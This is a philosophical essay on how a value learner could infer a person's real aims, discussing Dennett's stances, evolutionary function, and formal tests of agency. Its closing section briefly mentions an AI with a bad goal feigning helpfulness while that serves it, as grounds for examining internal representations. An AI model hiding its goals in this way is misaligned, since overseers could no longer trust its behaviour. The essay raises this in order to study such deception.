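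The brain evidence also does not show which side of the conflict to take. The woman's resolution to quit depends on her brain just as the urge does, since the systems that restrain urges are largely in the frontal cortex. Nothing about either system identifies it as the one that represents her values. The fact that she no longer enjoys the drug is not enough reason for the learner to discount the urge, because people value many things they do not enjoy, such as sitting up with a dying parent. Nor is it enough that cocaine acts on a system that evolved for other rewards. If that made the urge a malfunction, sexual desire would be malfunctioning in everyone who uses contraception, and so would parental love in anyone who adopts a stranger's child.

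To take a side, the learner needs a normative assumption, which is a premise about what counts as a person's goal or error. Observation alone does not supply it. One candidate is that the desires she endorses on reflection outrank the ones she would rather be without. A learner that accepts this would respond to the dopamine evidence by getting the pipe out of her sight. If it assumed instead that her strongest urges are her values, it would respond to the same evidence by buying her more cocaine.

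## If natural selection designed us, are our aims our own?

The woman's urge to smoke and her resolution to quit both depend on a brain that natural selection produced. If selection designed her, one might think her aims are not really hers. A thermostat's "goal" of keeping a room at 20 degrees belongs to the person who set it. Perhaps a person's aims belong to her genes in the same way, and a machine that served her genes would be serving their real owner.

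Dennett can seem to say this in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), which is also a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness. A belief can be about icebergs and a desire can be about tea, but an iceberg isn't about anything. The ink marks on a shopping list have only derived intentionality, because they are about eggs only as long as people use them that way. Many philosophers think the shopper's own thoughts have original intentionality, meaning that they are about eggs without getting their meaning from anyone. Dennett denied that anything has original intentionality, and he began his argument with a vending machine.

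### A vending machine in Panama

An American drinks machine contains a device for telling quarters (25-cent coins) from everything else. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, which we might take to mean "this is a quarter". Some worthless metal slugs also put it into Q, and we would call that a mistake. It counts as a mistake only because the people who built, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters. Nothing in the mechanism itself makes it a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters and slugs.

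Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. If a company ships one of these machines to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, a quarter-balboa will put it into the same physical state that a US quarter did before. Accepting the quarter-balboa is now correct, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

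Dennett and Haugeland ask what happens when the machine accepts its first balboa. They imagine that its counter, which stood at 1,435,792 when it left the United States, now goes up by one. Is the machine mistaking the balboa for a quarter, out of habit? Their answer depends on facts outside the machine. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, it has correctly identified a balboa. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones will mean something once somebody sees a use for the machine.

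Hardly anyone objects to this as an account of vending machines, but Dennett is more controversial when he applies "precisely the same morals" to people. He thinks a shopping list in someone's head has the same status as one on paper, and the meaning of each depends on its role in a larger scheme of purposes. In his view, if two interpretations of a thought fit that scheme equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

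### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett used a science-fiction story, which he retold in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), to explain where the larger scheme of purposes comes from for humans. A woman wants to be alive in 2401, and the only way is to spend the centuries until then frozen in a capsule. The capsule will need energy and protection long after everyone she knows is dead. She could build a fixed installation in a good spot, but it could not move if someone wanted to build a road there. So she builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger.

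She will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people have had the same idea, and their robots compete with hers for energy. Some could be useful allies and others are parasites, so hers has to judge quickly which to trust. It sets itself subsidiary goals that she could not have foreseen, and some of its projects last a century. Another robot may even persuade it to give up its mission. All its preferences descend from the ones she gave it, but they may no longer do her any good.

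If an artifact can have only derived intentionality, then everything the robot's states mean comes from its owner, even while it carries out a plan that will leave her to thaw. Dennett calls this view client centrism. But he also adopts the biologist Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, in which people are "survival machines" for their genes, just as the robot is for its owner. Anyone who accepts client centrism about the robot should therefore say that human meanings belong to the genes.

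Dennett recommends the alternative, which is to accept that the robot has acquired aims of its own by coping with problems during its "lifetime", and that people can do so too. He still holds that genes are the original source of human aims, but he thinks people can use experience and culture to become almost entirely independent sources of meaning. Even in 1987 he was willing to call human intentionality real, provided we recognise that it derives from natural selection.

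Dennett was surprised that many philosophers dismissed the comparison with survival machines as too radical. In *Postscript, 1994*, he pointed out that no biologist disputes the underlying fact that bodies are products of a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. He was right about the biology, but one can accept it and still doubt what he inferred from it.

### Do minds have meaning of their own?

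John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske all held that minds have original intentionality, for different reasons. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese characters. The man could follow the rules to give sensible written answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who program or use it.

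Fodor's view is easiest to see in a case that Dennett and Haugeland describe. Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Somebody then takes him to a planet that has no horses, only schmorses, which look just like horses. When Jones sees a schmorse, he may wrongly think it is a horse, or he may be having a new and correct thought about schmorses. Fodor holds that there is a fact about which thought Jones is having, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett treats the case the same way as the machine's first balboa.

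Dretske allowed that an artifact could acquire original intentionality through its own dealings with the world, but denied that it could have any when first made. Dennett asks how much experience would be enough. He thinks looking for the moment when borrowed meaning turns into real meaning is like looking for the first member of a species.

According to Dennett, Searle and Fodor concede that the hibernation robot is possible but insist that its states would not really mean anything. He finds this a hopelessly fine distinction, since the robot would manage its affairs just as skilfully either way. This does not quite refute Searle, whose point was that skilful behaviour can occur without understanding. On both views, however, a woman's aims can be her own. Searle and Fodor's view implies that they never belonged to anyone else, and Dennett's that they came from her genes but can become hers.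 They would belong to her genes only if client centrism were true of people, which neither side believes.

### Is being evolved like being programmed?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, objects to the comparison between natural selection and a programmer, first because selection may not explain why an organism has the traits it has. Suppose a mutation gives an animal sharper teeth and her daughter inherits them, while the mother's brother lacks the mutation and starves. Mutation and inheritance seem to explain the daughter's teeth, and her uncle's death seems irrelevant. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in this way that selection only eliminates animals and cannot explain the traits of those that remain.

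Karen Neander replied that selection can explain traits when its effects accumulate. An eye needs many mutations, and a later mutation is much more likely to occur in an animal that has the earlier ones if selection has already made such animals common. Nanay has defended Neander's side, so he claims only that Dennett relies on a controversial premise.

The second objection grants the premise. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his not spilling coffee. When we call a computer's purposes derived, we mean that a programmer's designing it for a calculation is enough to explain why it has that function. Dennett needs natural selection to be enough to explain our purposes in the same way.

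Selection favoured the hearts of a man's ancestors for pumping blood. This can give his own heart the function of pumping blood only if it is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers whether shape, descent or function could make it the same type. Shape cannot, because a fish's heart has a different structure, and a malformed human heart is still a heart. Descent cannot, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but is not a foreleg. Function would give the right groups, but the explanation would then assume the function it is meant to explain. Nanay concludes that a computer's purposes are derived in a sense in which human purposes are not, though he adds that this does not show that computers cannot think.

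If this objection succeeds, it counts against much more than Dennett's argument, because biologists could no longer explain the function of hearts by what selection favoured them for. One could probably escape the circle by grouping traits by both descent and recent selection. An eagle's wing would then be the same type of trait as its grandmother's because it descends from hers and selection has been favouring both for flight. Nanay thinks this still relies on function, but what selection favoured in the past is a different fact from the present function it explains. The example of the shirt is more useful because it shows that selection can help explain a woman's aims without her having borrowed them from it.

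### Do aims need an evolutionary history?

Dennett considers the intentional stance more basic than the design stance because he thinks we find functions by interpreting natural selection as we interpret people. An interpretation has to make sense of everything at once, so we always have some freedom in how we interpret functions, as well as thoughts.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan reverses the order. She thinks there are facts about what selection favoured a trait for, and that when we ascribe beliefs and desires, we are guessing at the effects of natural design. It may be vague whether a frog's tongue is for catching flies or food, but she thinks this vagueness does not spread to everything else about the frog.

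Millikan's view doesn't imply that the woman on the pill really wants to spread her genes. Millikan gives the example of chameleons, which have a mechanism for matching their skin to whatever they are sitting on. If a chameleon sits on a tablecloth that no chameleon has ever seen, the new pattern on its skin has the function of matching that tablecloth. On her theory, desires work similarly. Selection favoured the capacity to form desires because desires helped to bring about what was desired. The woman's desire to finish a degree therefore has the function of helping her to finish it, although none of the ancestors on whom selection acted had heard of a degree.

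In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that we can attribute aims without knowing anything about evolution, as people did for centuries before anyone had thought of it. His test is whether we need the aim to say what different pieces of behaviour have in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical is enough to explain the movement, and we don't need to mention a desire for food. Another animal may run, swim, climb or kill, in response to many different sights and smells. If all these occasions have in common only that the animal can get food by doing what it does, we have good reason to say that it wants food.

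Dennett thought that we need evolution to make sense of error. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and occasionally at a piece of windblown bark. As with Petersen's frog, we might say that it mistook the bark for a fly, or that it was after small dark things and made no mistake. Dennett would ask why selection favoured the snapping. Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it also catches flies in other ways, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it is after flies and was wrong about the bark.

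Bennett considers the vending machine a bad example. It is too simple to have aims, so it doesn't matter that we can identify its errors only by asking what its owners want. An animal's behaviour is rich enough for us to identify its errors without asking what an owner wants. The machine's purpose also changes when new owners want it to accept balboas, whereas nothing that happens to an animal now can change what selection favoured in its ancestors.

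Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that he had picked a very simple device so that nobody would suspect a hidden fact about its errors. He challenged his opponents to say what feature of more complicated cases brings in a new principle, and thought that Bennett had not found one. He pointed out that where one theorist sees an animal that wants food, another may see only a long list of separate reflexes.

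Bennett's answer depends on what we can expect an animal to do next. Suppose we have seen it run, swim and climb for food. We might expect it to dig when digging is the only way to get food, either because selection preserved a whole set of mechanisms because they get food, or because the animal learns from experience which movements get food. Bennett thinks either reason is enough, and that an animal that could learn but had never evolved would be biologically lunatic but not inconceivable. Dennett agreed about the two reasons and could not see how Bennett's view differed from his own. The views do differ, because if learning alone is enough, an evolutionary history is only one of the things that can justify us in attributing aims, and a creature could have aims without it.

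### A duplicate with no past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described an imaginary creature called Swampman. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact molecular duplicate of him. The duplicate walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write articles on philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise the friends, because he had never met them, or mean anything by his words, because he had never learned them.

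Suppose the same thing happens to the woman on the pill. Her duplicate goes home, takes the next pill in the packet and says she doesn't want a child at present. A value learner that took the design stance, with natural selection as the designer, would find no purposes in the duplicate. Her heart pumps blood, but it has no selected function because she has no ancestors. From the intentional stance, the learner would ascribe almost the same aims to her as to the original woman.

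Millikan accepts that an accidental duplicate of a person would have no beliefs or desires, and strictly speaking not even a heart. Bennett's approach suggests that the duplicate would have beliefs and desires, because she would act as flexibly as the original in any situation and could learn from experience. Dennett's position is less clear. In the writings that Bennett criticises, he holds that we cannot ascribe beliefs and desires to people without assumptions about "what Mother Nature had in mind", and natural selection played no part in producing the duplicate. But in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* Dennett objects to Dretske's insistence on the right sort of past. He thinks a creature's past matters less than whether it is disposed to respond flexibly to whatever comes next, and the duplicate has that disposition from her first moment.

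It seems better to say that the duplicate has aims. If she stepped on a nail and asked for help, it would be absurd for a doctor to conclude that she didn't want help because selection had not shaped her. Davidson's argument is stronger for aims that involve particular people. The duplicate seems to want to ring her sister, but she has no sister and has never met the woman whose number she dials. So her lack of a past may affect whom she can have desires about, but not whether she has desires. Even this is a lot to conclude from such a far-fetched case. A defender of Millikan can also say that a theory of actual hearts and desires need not cover miraculous ones.

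### From a designer's product to a designer's aims

Even if natural selection is the source of every human aim, it doesn't follow that those aims belong to selection. That conclusion assumes that whoever gives someone an aim also owns it, which is false in ordinary cases. A father may teach his daughter to love music because he wants company at concerts. Her love of music came from him and suited his purposes, but it is hers, and it may well outlast his interest in concerts.

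The same is true of the hibernation robot. Once another robot has talked it out of its mission, it pursues something its owner would hate. The owner's aim and the robot's can hardly be the same, since achieving one would defeat the other. Dennett remarks that this does not happen with simpler survival machines. We can explain everything a plant does by treating it just as a device for protecting what is inside it, but we cannot explain everything the robot does this way. An aim can be one's own without such conflict, though. A woman who wants four children has an aim of her own, even if it would also suit her genes. And if attributing beliefs to natural selection explains nothing, as von Bülow argues, it is doubtful that selection is an agent to which her aims could belong.

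Dennett's account of artifacts gives another reason to resist the step. In his 1990 paper on interpretation, he argues that an inventor does not have the final say on what an invention is for. Someone may set out to make a new kind of alarm clock and produce something useful only as a paperweight. Alan Turing and John von Neumann might have disowned word processing as a use for their machine, but the computer is very good at it. People buy old flat-irons to use as bookends, and an obsolete mainframe makes a good anchor for a large boat. If an inventor's intentions don't settle what an invention is for, it is hard to see why natural selection should settle what people are for.

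Dennett holds that an artifact's users, like its inventor, lack the final word on what it is for, because uses can change quickly and users do not know everything. It would be alarming to give users that authority over human beings. Slaveholders used slaves, but that did not give them any authority over what the slaves wanted.

Dennett extends the warning to what people say about themselves. He thinks we can often judge better what a thing is for if we ignore the fossil record, the development records of machines, what authors say about their texts and what people say they want. This is awkward for anyone who defends the woman's aims simply by appealing to her word. She could be mistaken, like the man who said he was angry about a broken promise when he was jealous. But her word can be good evidence without being final. It also differs from the other items on Dennett's list, such as fossils,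 because her saying that she doesn't want a child is part of the behaviour an interpreter has to explain. An interpreter who decides that she does want one must also account for why she keeps saying the opposite.

Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen criticised Dennett's account of artifacts in 2008. He holds that we find out what a thing is for by working out what it would be best at, and that this is more reliable than going by its maker's intentions. Drawing on research in cognitive psychology and archaeology, they argue that makers' intentions are crucial to interpretation, and that we need them to keep our interpretations simple and precise. One of Dennett's own examples, a type of stone hand axe that human ancestors made for perhaps a million years, suggests why. Its shape seems poorly suited to holding and chopping, and Dennett mentions the possibility that it was a projectile, since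 it is shaped rather like a frisbee. An object can be good for many things that nobody made it for, so it helps to know what its makers were trying to do.

If Vaesen and van Amerongen are right, designers have more authority over artifacts than Dennett allows. But natural selection would still lack that authority, because it has no intentions for an interpreter to discover. Even a designer with clear intentions would settle only what a creature was for. Dennett treats what a thing is for and what its states mean as parallel questions, and holds that no deeper fact guarantees an answer to either. For people, the two questions can have different answers. For example, a couple may have a child so that someone will inherit the farm, but the child may want to be a dentist.

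### The robot's rebellion

The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich accepts that people are survival machines for genes, but argues that they can put their own interests first. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he explains how such machines could have come to have interests of their own. A bacterium's genes can more or less fix its response to each situation it meets, but a large animal that lives for decades will meet too many situations for that. Engineers had a similar problem with vehicles on Mars. Radio signals take too long to arrive for anyone on Earth to steer the vehicles, so the engineers had to give them general goals and enough intelligence to work out the details. An animal with general goals and flexible intelligence can find ways of satisfying its goals that do nothing for its genes.

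Stanovich calls the mind's fast, automatic processes TASS, short for "the autonomous set of systems". According to *Metapsychology*'s review of his book, TASS usually serves people's interests by serving their genes' interests, but when the two diverge it serves the genes. People can then use slower, analytic reasoning to override it. *Prospect*'s review, *What drives the human*, gives the example of someone who means to avoid chocolate but buys a bar anyway, because TASS often overrides such intentions. It also cites contraception, which lets people pursue their own goal of pleasure while frustrating the genes' "goal" of reproduction.

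*Break the shackles of genes and memes and escape to utopia*, a more critical review in *Times Higher Education*, argues that genes are the wrong level for discussing the meaning of life, just as physics is the wrong level for discussing what colour means. The objection is fair if Stanovich expects genetics to reveal what people should live for, but it does not apply to his more modest claim that what is good for a person can differ from what spreads her genes.

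The word "rebellion" is also misleading because a woman who uses contraception is using reason to satisfy an automatic desire without getting pregnant, not to defeat that desire. Her desire for sex is as much a product of evolution as the craving for chocolate. Likewise, a woman who loves her adopted child is relying on feelings that spread her ancestors' genes, and she has no reason to rebel against them. So the fact that an aim comes from TASS does not show that it belongs to her genes rather than to her.

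An aim can also come from culture without being the woman's own. Stanovich also warns about memes, Dawkins's name for ideas and habits that spread from person to person by copying. Like a chain letter, a meme can spread because it is catchy, whether or not it does its holders any good. The woman's wish to finish a degree may owe a lot to her parents and to universities' advertising. But if an aim had to be free of all such influences to be hers, she would have no aims of her own.

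A more useful question is whether a person would keep an aim after learning where it came from. A woman might stop wanting a degree if she learned that she wanted it only because an advertisement had convinced her that nobody could get a job without one. But she would almost certainly go on loving her adopted child after learning that her love depends on a mechanism that once spread her ancestors' genes.

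## Can predictive success tell a value learner which stance to take?

A value learner might not have to settle who owns a person's aims. It could treat the stances as rival forecasting methods and adopt whichever best predicts what the woman on the pill will do. Dennett encourages this idea. He thinks we are free to take the intentional stance towards anything, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

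But correct predictions justify the intentional stance only if we could not easily have made them without it. In *True Believers*, Dennett considers the lectern in the room where he is speaking. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay still, but we already knew that it would, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit.

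### Patterns and noise

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) made this test more exact by borrowing an idea from data compression. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot, while stating the rule takes far fewer. If nine dots are misprinted, we can list their positions at about ten bits each, so the rule and the list together take little more than 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the most efficient list of errors takes about 730 bits, so the rule saves less, and if half are wrong it saves nothing.

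For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He thinks beliefs and desires pass this test because we can predict a great deal about people from a short list of them.

He uses the Game of Life, a simulation invented by the mathematician John Conway, to show how much work a change of stance can save. Each square of a grid is on or off. At every tick, a square with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and any other square goes off. Anyone who applies this rule to every square is taking the physical stance and will never predict wrongly. In principle, one could build a computer out of perhaps ten trillion squares and have it play chess. An observer who recognised the computer could take the design stance and follow its program. One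 who recognised a chess player could take the intentional stance and look for white's best move, instead of updating trillions of squares hundreds of thousands of times. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray squares might damage it.

Dennett accepts that where the stances disagree, predictions from the physical stance are more reliable than those from the design stance, which are more reliable than those from the intentional stance. The more reliable stances take more computation to use. So if accuracy were all that mattered, a value learner with unlimited computing power would use physics and never ascribe a desire to anyone.

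Dennett had already imagined such a predictor in *True Believers*, in response to an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians can predict the closing level of the stock market days ahead by tracking particles, without ever treating anyone as a broker. Nozick's objection is that people would then seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern if they didn't see what different ways of placing the same order have in common. When a broker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, or another broker's, would have had the same effect on the market, because each would have been an order for those 500 shares.

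In the same story a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers her phone. She says that her husband may come home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only by calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a crossing five miles away and so avoid a collision.

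The Martian example shows that the intentional pattern exists even for those who don't need it, but not that it is the only pattern. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule and expects few. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call one of the patterns more real. He then has them interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. Here too Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about whose interpretation is right, and that the choice between them would then be practical.

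A value learner looking after Ella has to care more about which account it uses than a gambler does, because a gambler can write off a lost bet as noise. Dennett's view that such ties hardly ever arise with human beings is somewhat reassuring. But the criterion allows two patterns in the same life to be real at once, so a biologist's pattern and an interpreter's might both pass.

### Agent or device?

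*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison of stances into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, which responds to its inputs according to a rule, or as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo also only reacts to its inputs, but it is much easier to say that it wants to win at Go than to describe it as a device, which means listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights.

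Their method averages over many possible devices and many possible agents. If neither kind is more likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the average probability of the observed behaviour among the agents, and *D* is its average probability among the devices.

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in the square ahead. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, which makes 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, devices. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. Both kinds can depart from their rule or goal now and then. Orseau and colleagues report results equivalent to these odds:

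| What the triangle does | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
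| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The detour is stronger evidence of agency than the direct route because the second balloon is hard to reach, and a device following a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. The direct route is short enough that a device could take it fairly easily.

The odds for the triangle that changes direction depend on the special assumption that an agent may switch goals along the way. If an agent can have only one fixed goal, the odds for the same path are about a trillion to 1 in favour of the device. Baker and colleagues found that an interpreter who allows for too few goals mistakes a second goal for error. Here the interpreter makes a worse mistake and takes the agent for a device.

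The odds also depend on which goals are on the list. The triangle that turns at walls might want to avoid them, but the comparison includes only agents that want balloons. Orseau and colleagues think the simple rule would make such a desire unnecessary. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge as well as the system.

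If a learner applied this method to the woman on the pill, her mornings would make her look like a device. The rule "When she wakes up, she takes a pill" predicts hundreds of mornings almost perfectly without mentioning a goal. She looks like an agent when something goes wrong. If the pharmacy has run out, she tries another one, and if she can't find the pill anywhere, she asks her partner to use a condom. Describing her as a device would take a separate rule for each of these responses, while a desire to avoid pregnancy accounts for all of them.

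### Interpretations that are merely consistent

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we already know how a system works physically, and ask whether we can read beliefs and a goal into its internal states without contradiction, instead of comparing predictions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act well without seeing everything that matters.) When the system receives new information, its next state must represent the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the old belief. The system must also always take an action that is best for the goal, given its beliefs.

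Suppose a machine records coin tosses. It adds one to a counter for every head, subtracts one for every tail, and bets on heads whenever the counter is above zero. We can interpret the counter as a belief about whether the coin lands heads two times in three or one time in three. Each head doubles the odds on the first possibility, so a count of 3 means odds of 8 to 1. The beliefs follow Bayes' rule and the bets are the best ones for a machine that wants to win, so the interpretation is consistent. The interpretation would fail if the machine sometimes failed to count a head.

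But another interpretation works just as well. If the two possibilities are heads three times in four and heads one time in four, each head triples the odds, and a count of 3 means 27 to 1. Neither belief has to be true of the actual coin, because Biehl and Virgo require only that the beliefs within an interpretation be consistent with each other. Their standard is also too strict for people, because it requires exact updating by Bayes' rule, so a single lapse of memory would rule out most of the interpretations we would want to give.

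McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only how a system would respond to any series of inputs, not its internal states. They attribute to the system a goal and an environment that it "believes" it is in. The attribution is permissible if the behaviour gives the best possible chance of achieving the goal at least once in that environment.

McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always update the beliefs we attribute to an optimal agent by Bayes' rule, provided that we also assume at each step that the agent has not yet succeeded. Suppose a man wants to warn his sister. He has sent her an email, and there is a 90% chance that she has read it and gone to their mother's house. Otherwise she is still at home. If he can make only one phone call, he should ring her home, because the call matters only if she has not read the email. He acts as if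 he were sure that she was at home, so an observer who inferred his beliefs directly from the call would get them wrong.

Another theorem in the same framework is more troubling for a value learner. It shows that every system has at least one permissible interpretation as an agent. For example, if nothing a system does could affect its success, then anything it does is optimal. And if a system always responds in the same way to the same history, there is an interpretation on which its behaviour is the only optimal one. We can say it believes that any departure from that behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of success.

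This result proves formally what the lectern example illustrates. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues say that their work calls into question whether Orseau and colleagues' way of telling agents from non-agents can work even in principle. The doubt is justified if the task is to sort systems into two natural kinds by asking whether any goal fits. It is a weaker objection to comparing how useful two descriptions are, which is closer to what Orseau and colleagues calculate.

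Dennett's criterion also excludes the trivial interpretations. To specify the woman's belief that she must do exactly what she does, we have to list everything she does, so the description is no shorter than the bare record of her actions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better or more natural. They suspect that the answer depends on the limits of real agents' memory and reasoning. For now, consistency rules out very little, so a learner also needs some measure of predictive value.

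### The stance that the formal work leaves out

None of these papers compares the intentional stance with the design stance. Orseau and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore the design stance, Biehl and Virgo set it aside in a parenthesis, and McGregor and colleagues model only the intentional and physical stances. The devices in the grid are not a pure case of the physical stance, because a rule like "turn right at a wall" contains no physics. Such a rule resembles a line from a program, but without any account of what the program is for.

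A value learner therefore can't use the published odds to choose between a person's evolved functions and her own aims, but we can still work out roughly how the two would compare in predictive success.

Dennett remarks that the design stance lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring, but that we need the physical stance to predict what it will do if it is filled with liquid helium. Contraception is a little like the helium, since it creates a condition that sexual desire was not shaped by natural selection to handle. If we assume that the desire will have its selected effect, we will wrongly predict children. We can do better by moving to the intentional stance, without going down to physics. For example, we can predict that a woman using contraception will renew her prescription before she goes on holiday.

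The design stance predicts better if we expect evolved mechanisms only to run, not to still have the effects they once had. We can then predict that she will grow attached to an adopted child. Her beliefs and plans would be of little help with that, but they are much more useful for predicting which clinic she will visit and what she will say there.

Which stance predicts better depends on the questions asked, and a learner built only to forecast would use both. But when the design stance predicts well in modern conditions, it does so because the learner knows which mechanisms a person has. The further claim that the purpose of those mechanisms is to spread her genes adds little to a forecast of her behaviour and often makes it worse.

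### Would she act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does. It might classify a rock as an agent because the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, even though the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects, and link this to Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent to act.

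Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it means to go only 75% of the time, and otherwise slides the other way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left most of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. It will also start trying to go left if they leave the cheese on the right but make the floor so slippery that it usually slides the opposite way from the one it tries.

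The method can distinguish an agent's goals from its means. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenters gave it cheese regardless of where it was, the ice would no longer influence its choice. Kenton and colleagues use this sort of difference to identify the cheese as the goal.

People pass the test easily, partly because we can tell them what has changed. If the woman read that her pills came from a faulty batch, she would ring the pharmacy. We can test whether she is pursuing fitness in the same way. If a doctor tells her that her adopted son is allergic to peanuts, she will cook something different that evening. Now suppose a DNA test shows that the boy is her brother's son, so that his relatedness to her is 1/4 and not zero. She would be astonished, but she would hardly start feeding him better, although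 his survival would now help to spread her genes. Her behaviour responds much more to changes in what affects the child's health than to changes in what he does for her fitness.

Over many generations, a lineage behaves differently. In populations that kept cattle, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread over thousands of years. No individual adapted in this way, but people who could digest milk left more descendants, so the lineage changed once drinking milk had a new effect on reproduction. By the causal test, a lineage together with the process of selection looks like an agent, with reproduction taking the place of the cheese.

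Kenton and colleagues discuss a parallel case. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so it fails the test for agency. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat counts as an agent only when we include the process that created it. The same is usually true of a machine trained by reinforcement learning once it stops learning, since only further training would change what it does.

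The test doesn't require beliefs, so a lineage can pass it even if von Bülow is right that selection has no beliefs. Passing is therefore weak evidence that selection has desires. A lineage also can't respond to new information, because it changes only after a trait has affected births and deaths.

The comparison with the thermostat gives a learner a better reason than accuracy alone to prefer the intentional stance. The woman herself adapts, so we don't have to bring in natural selection to find something that does, whereas with the thermostat we have to bring in its designers. Some of her tastes, such as her liking for sugar, stay fixed whatever she learns. But we should expect that of an agent's desires, just as the mouse still wants cheese when the ice gets worse.

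*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) identifies a technical weakness in the test. The test relies on separating ordinary variables, such as where the mouse is, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is, but Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same situation can be described with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent only when the description includes them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this problem by using ordinary causal models, and returns to the idea that a reason moves a system if knowing the reason helps us predict what the system does. The weakness affects the formal procedure more than the example of the woman, because we don't need to classify any variables before asking what she would do if her pills stopped working.

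### Measuring goal-directedness in 2026

Recent work measures how goal-directed AI systems are, and some of its tests could apply to people too. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), Chiappetta and Mahari propose a score with five parts: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. They base it on American case law and philosophical accounts of intent. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system gets the lowest score for purpose if it has no representation of a goal and only reacts. To score higher, it has to keep its goal when instructions are ambiguous, when someone tries to divert it, and from one exchange to the next. The scores are meant to show regulators and developers when a system needs closer oversight, although Chiappetta and Mahari leave further validation to later work.

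The woman would score well on all five parts, but so would someone secretly devoted to spreading her genes who planned accordingly. Such a score measures how strongly a system pursues goals, and a value learner also has to know which goals it pursues.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task is weaker evidence of a system's real goal when the system is more capable. A machine with a bad goal may behave helpfully because that is useful to it for now, which is a reason to examine its internal representations as well as its behaviour. The warning applies less to the woman, since hardly anyone would pretend for decades not to want children as part of a plan to have more. It still shows why a learner should not settle for a long record of successful predictions.

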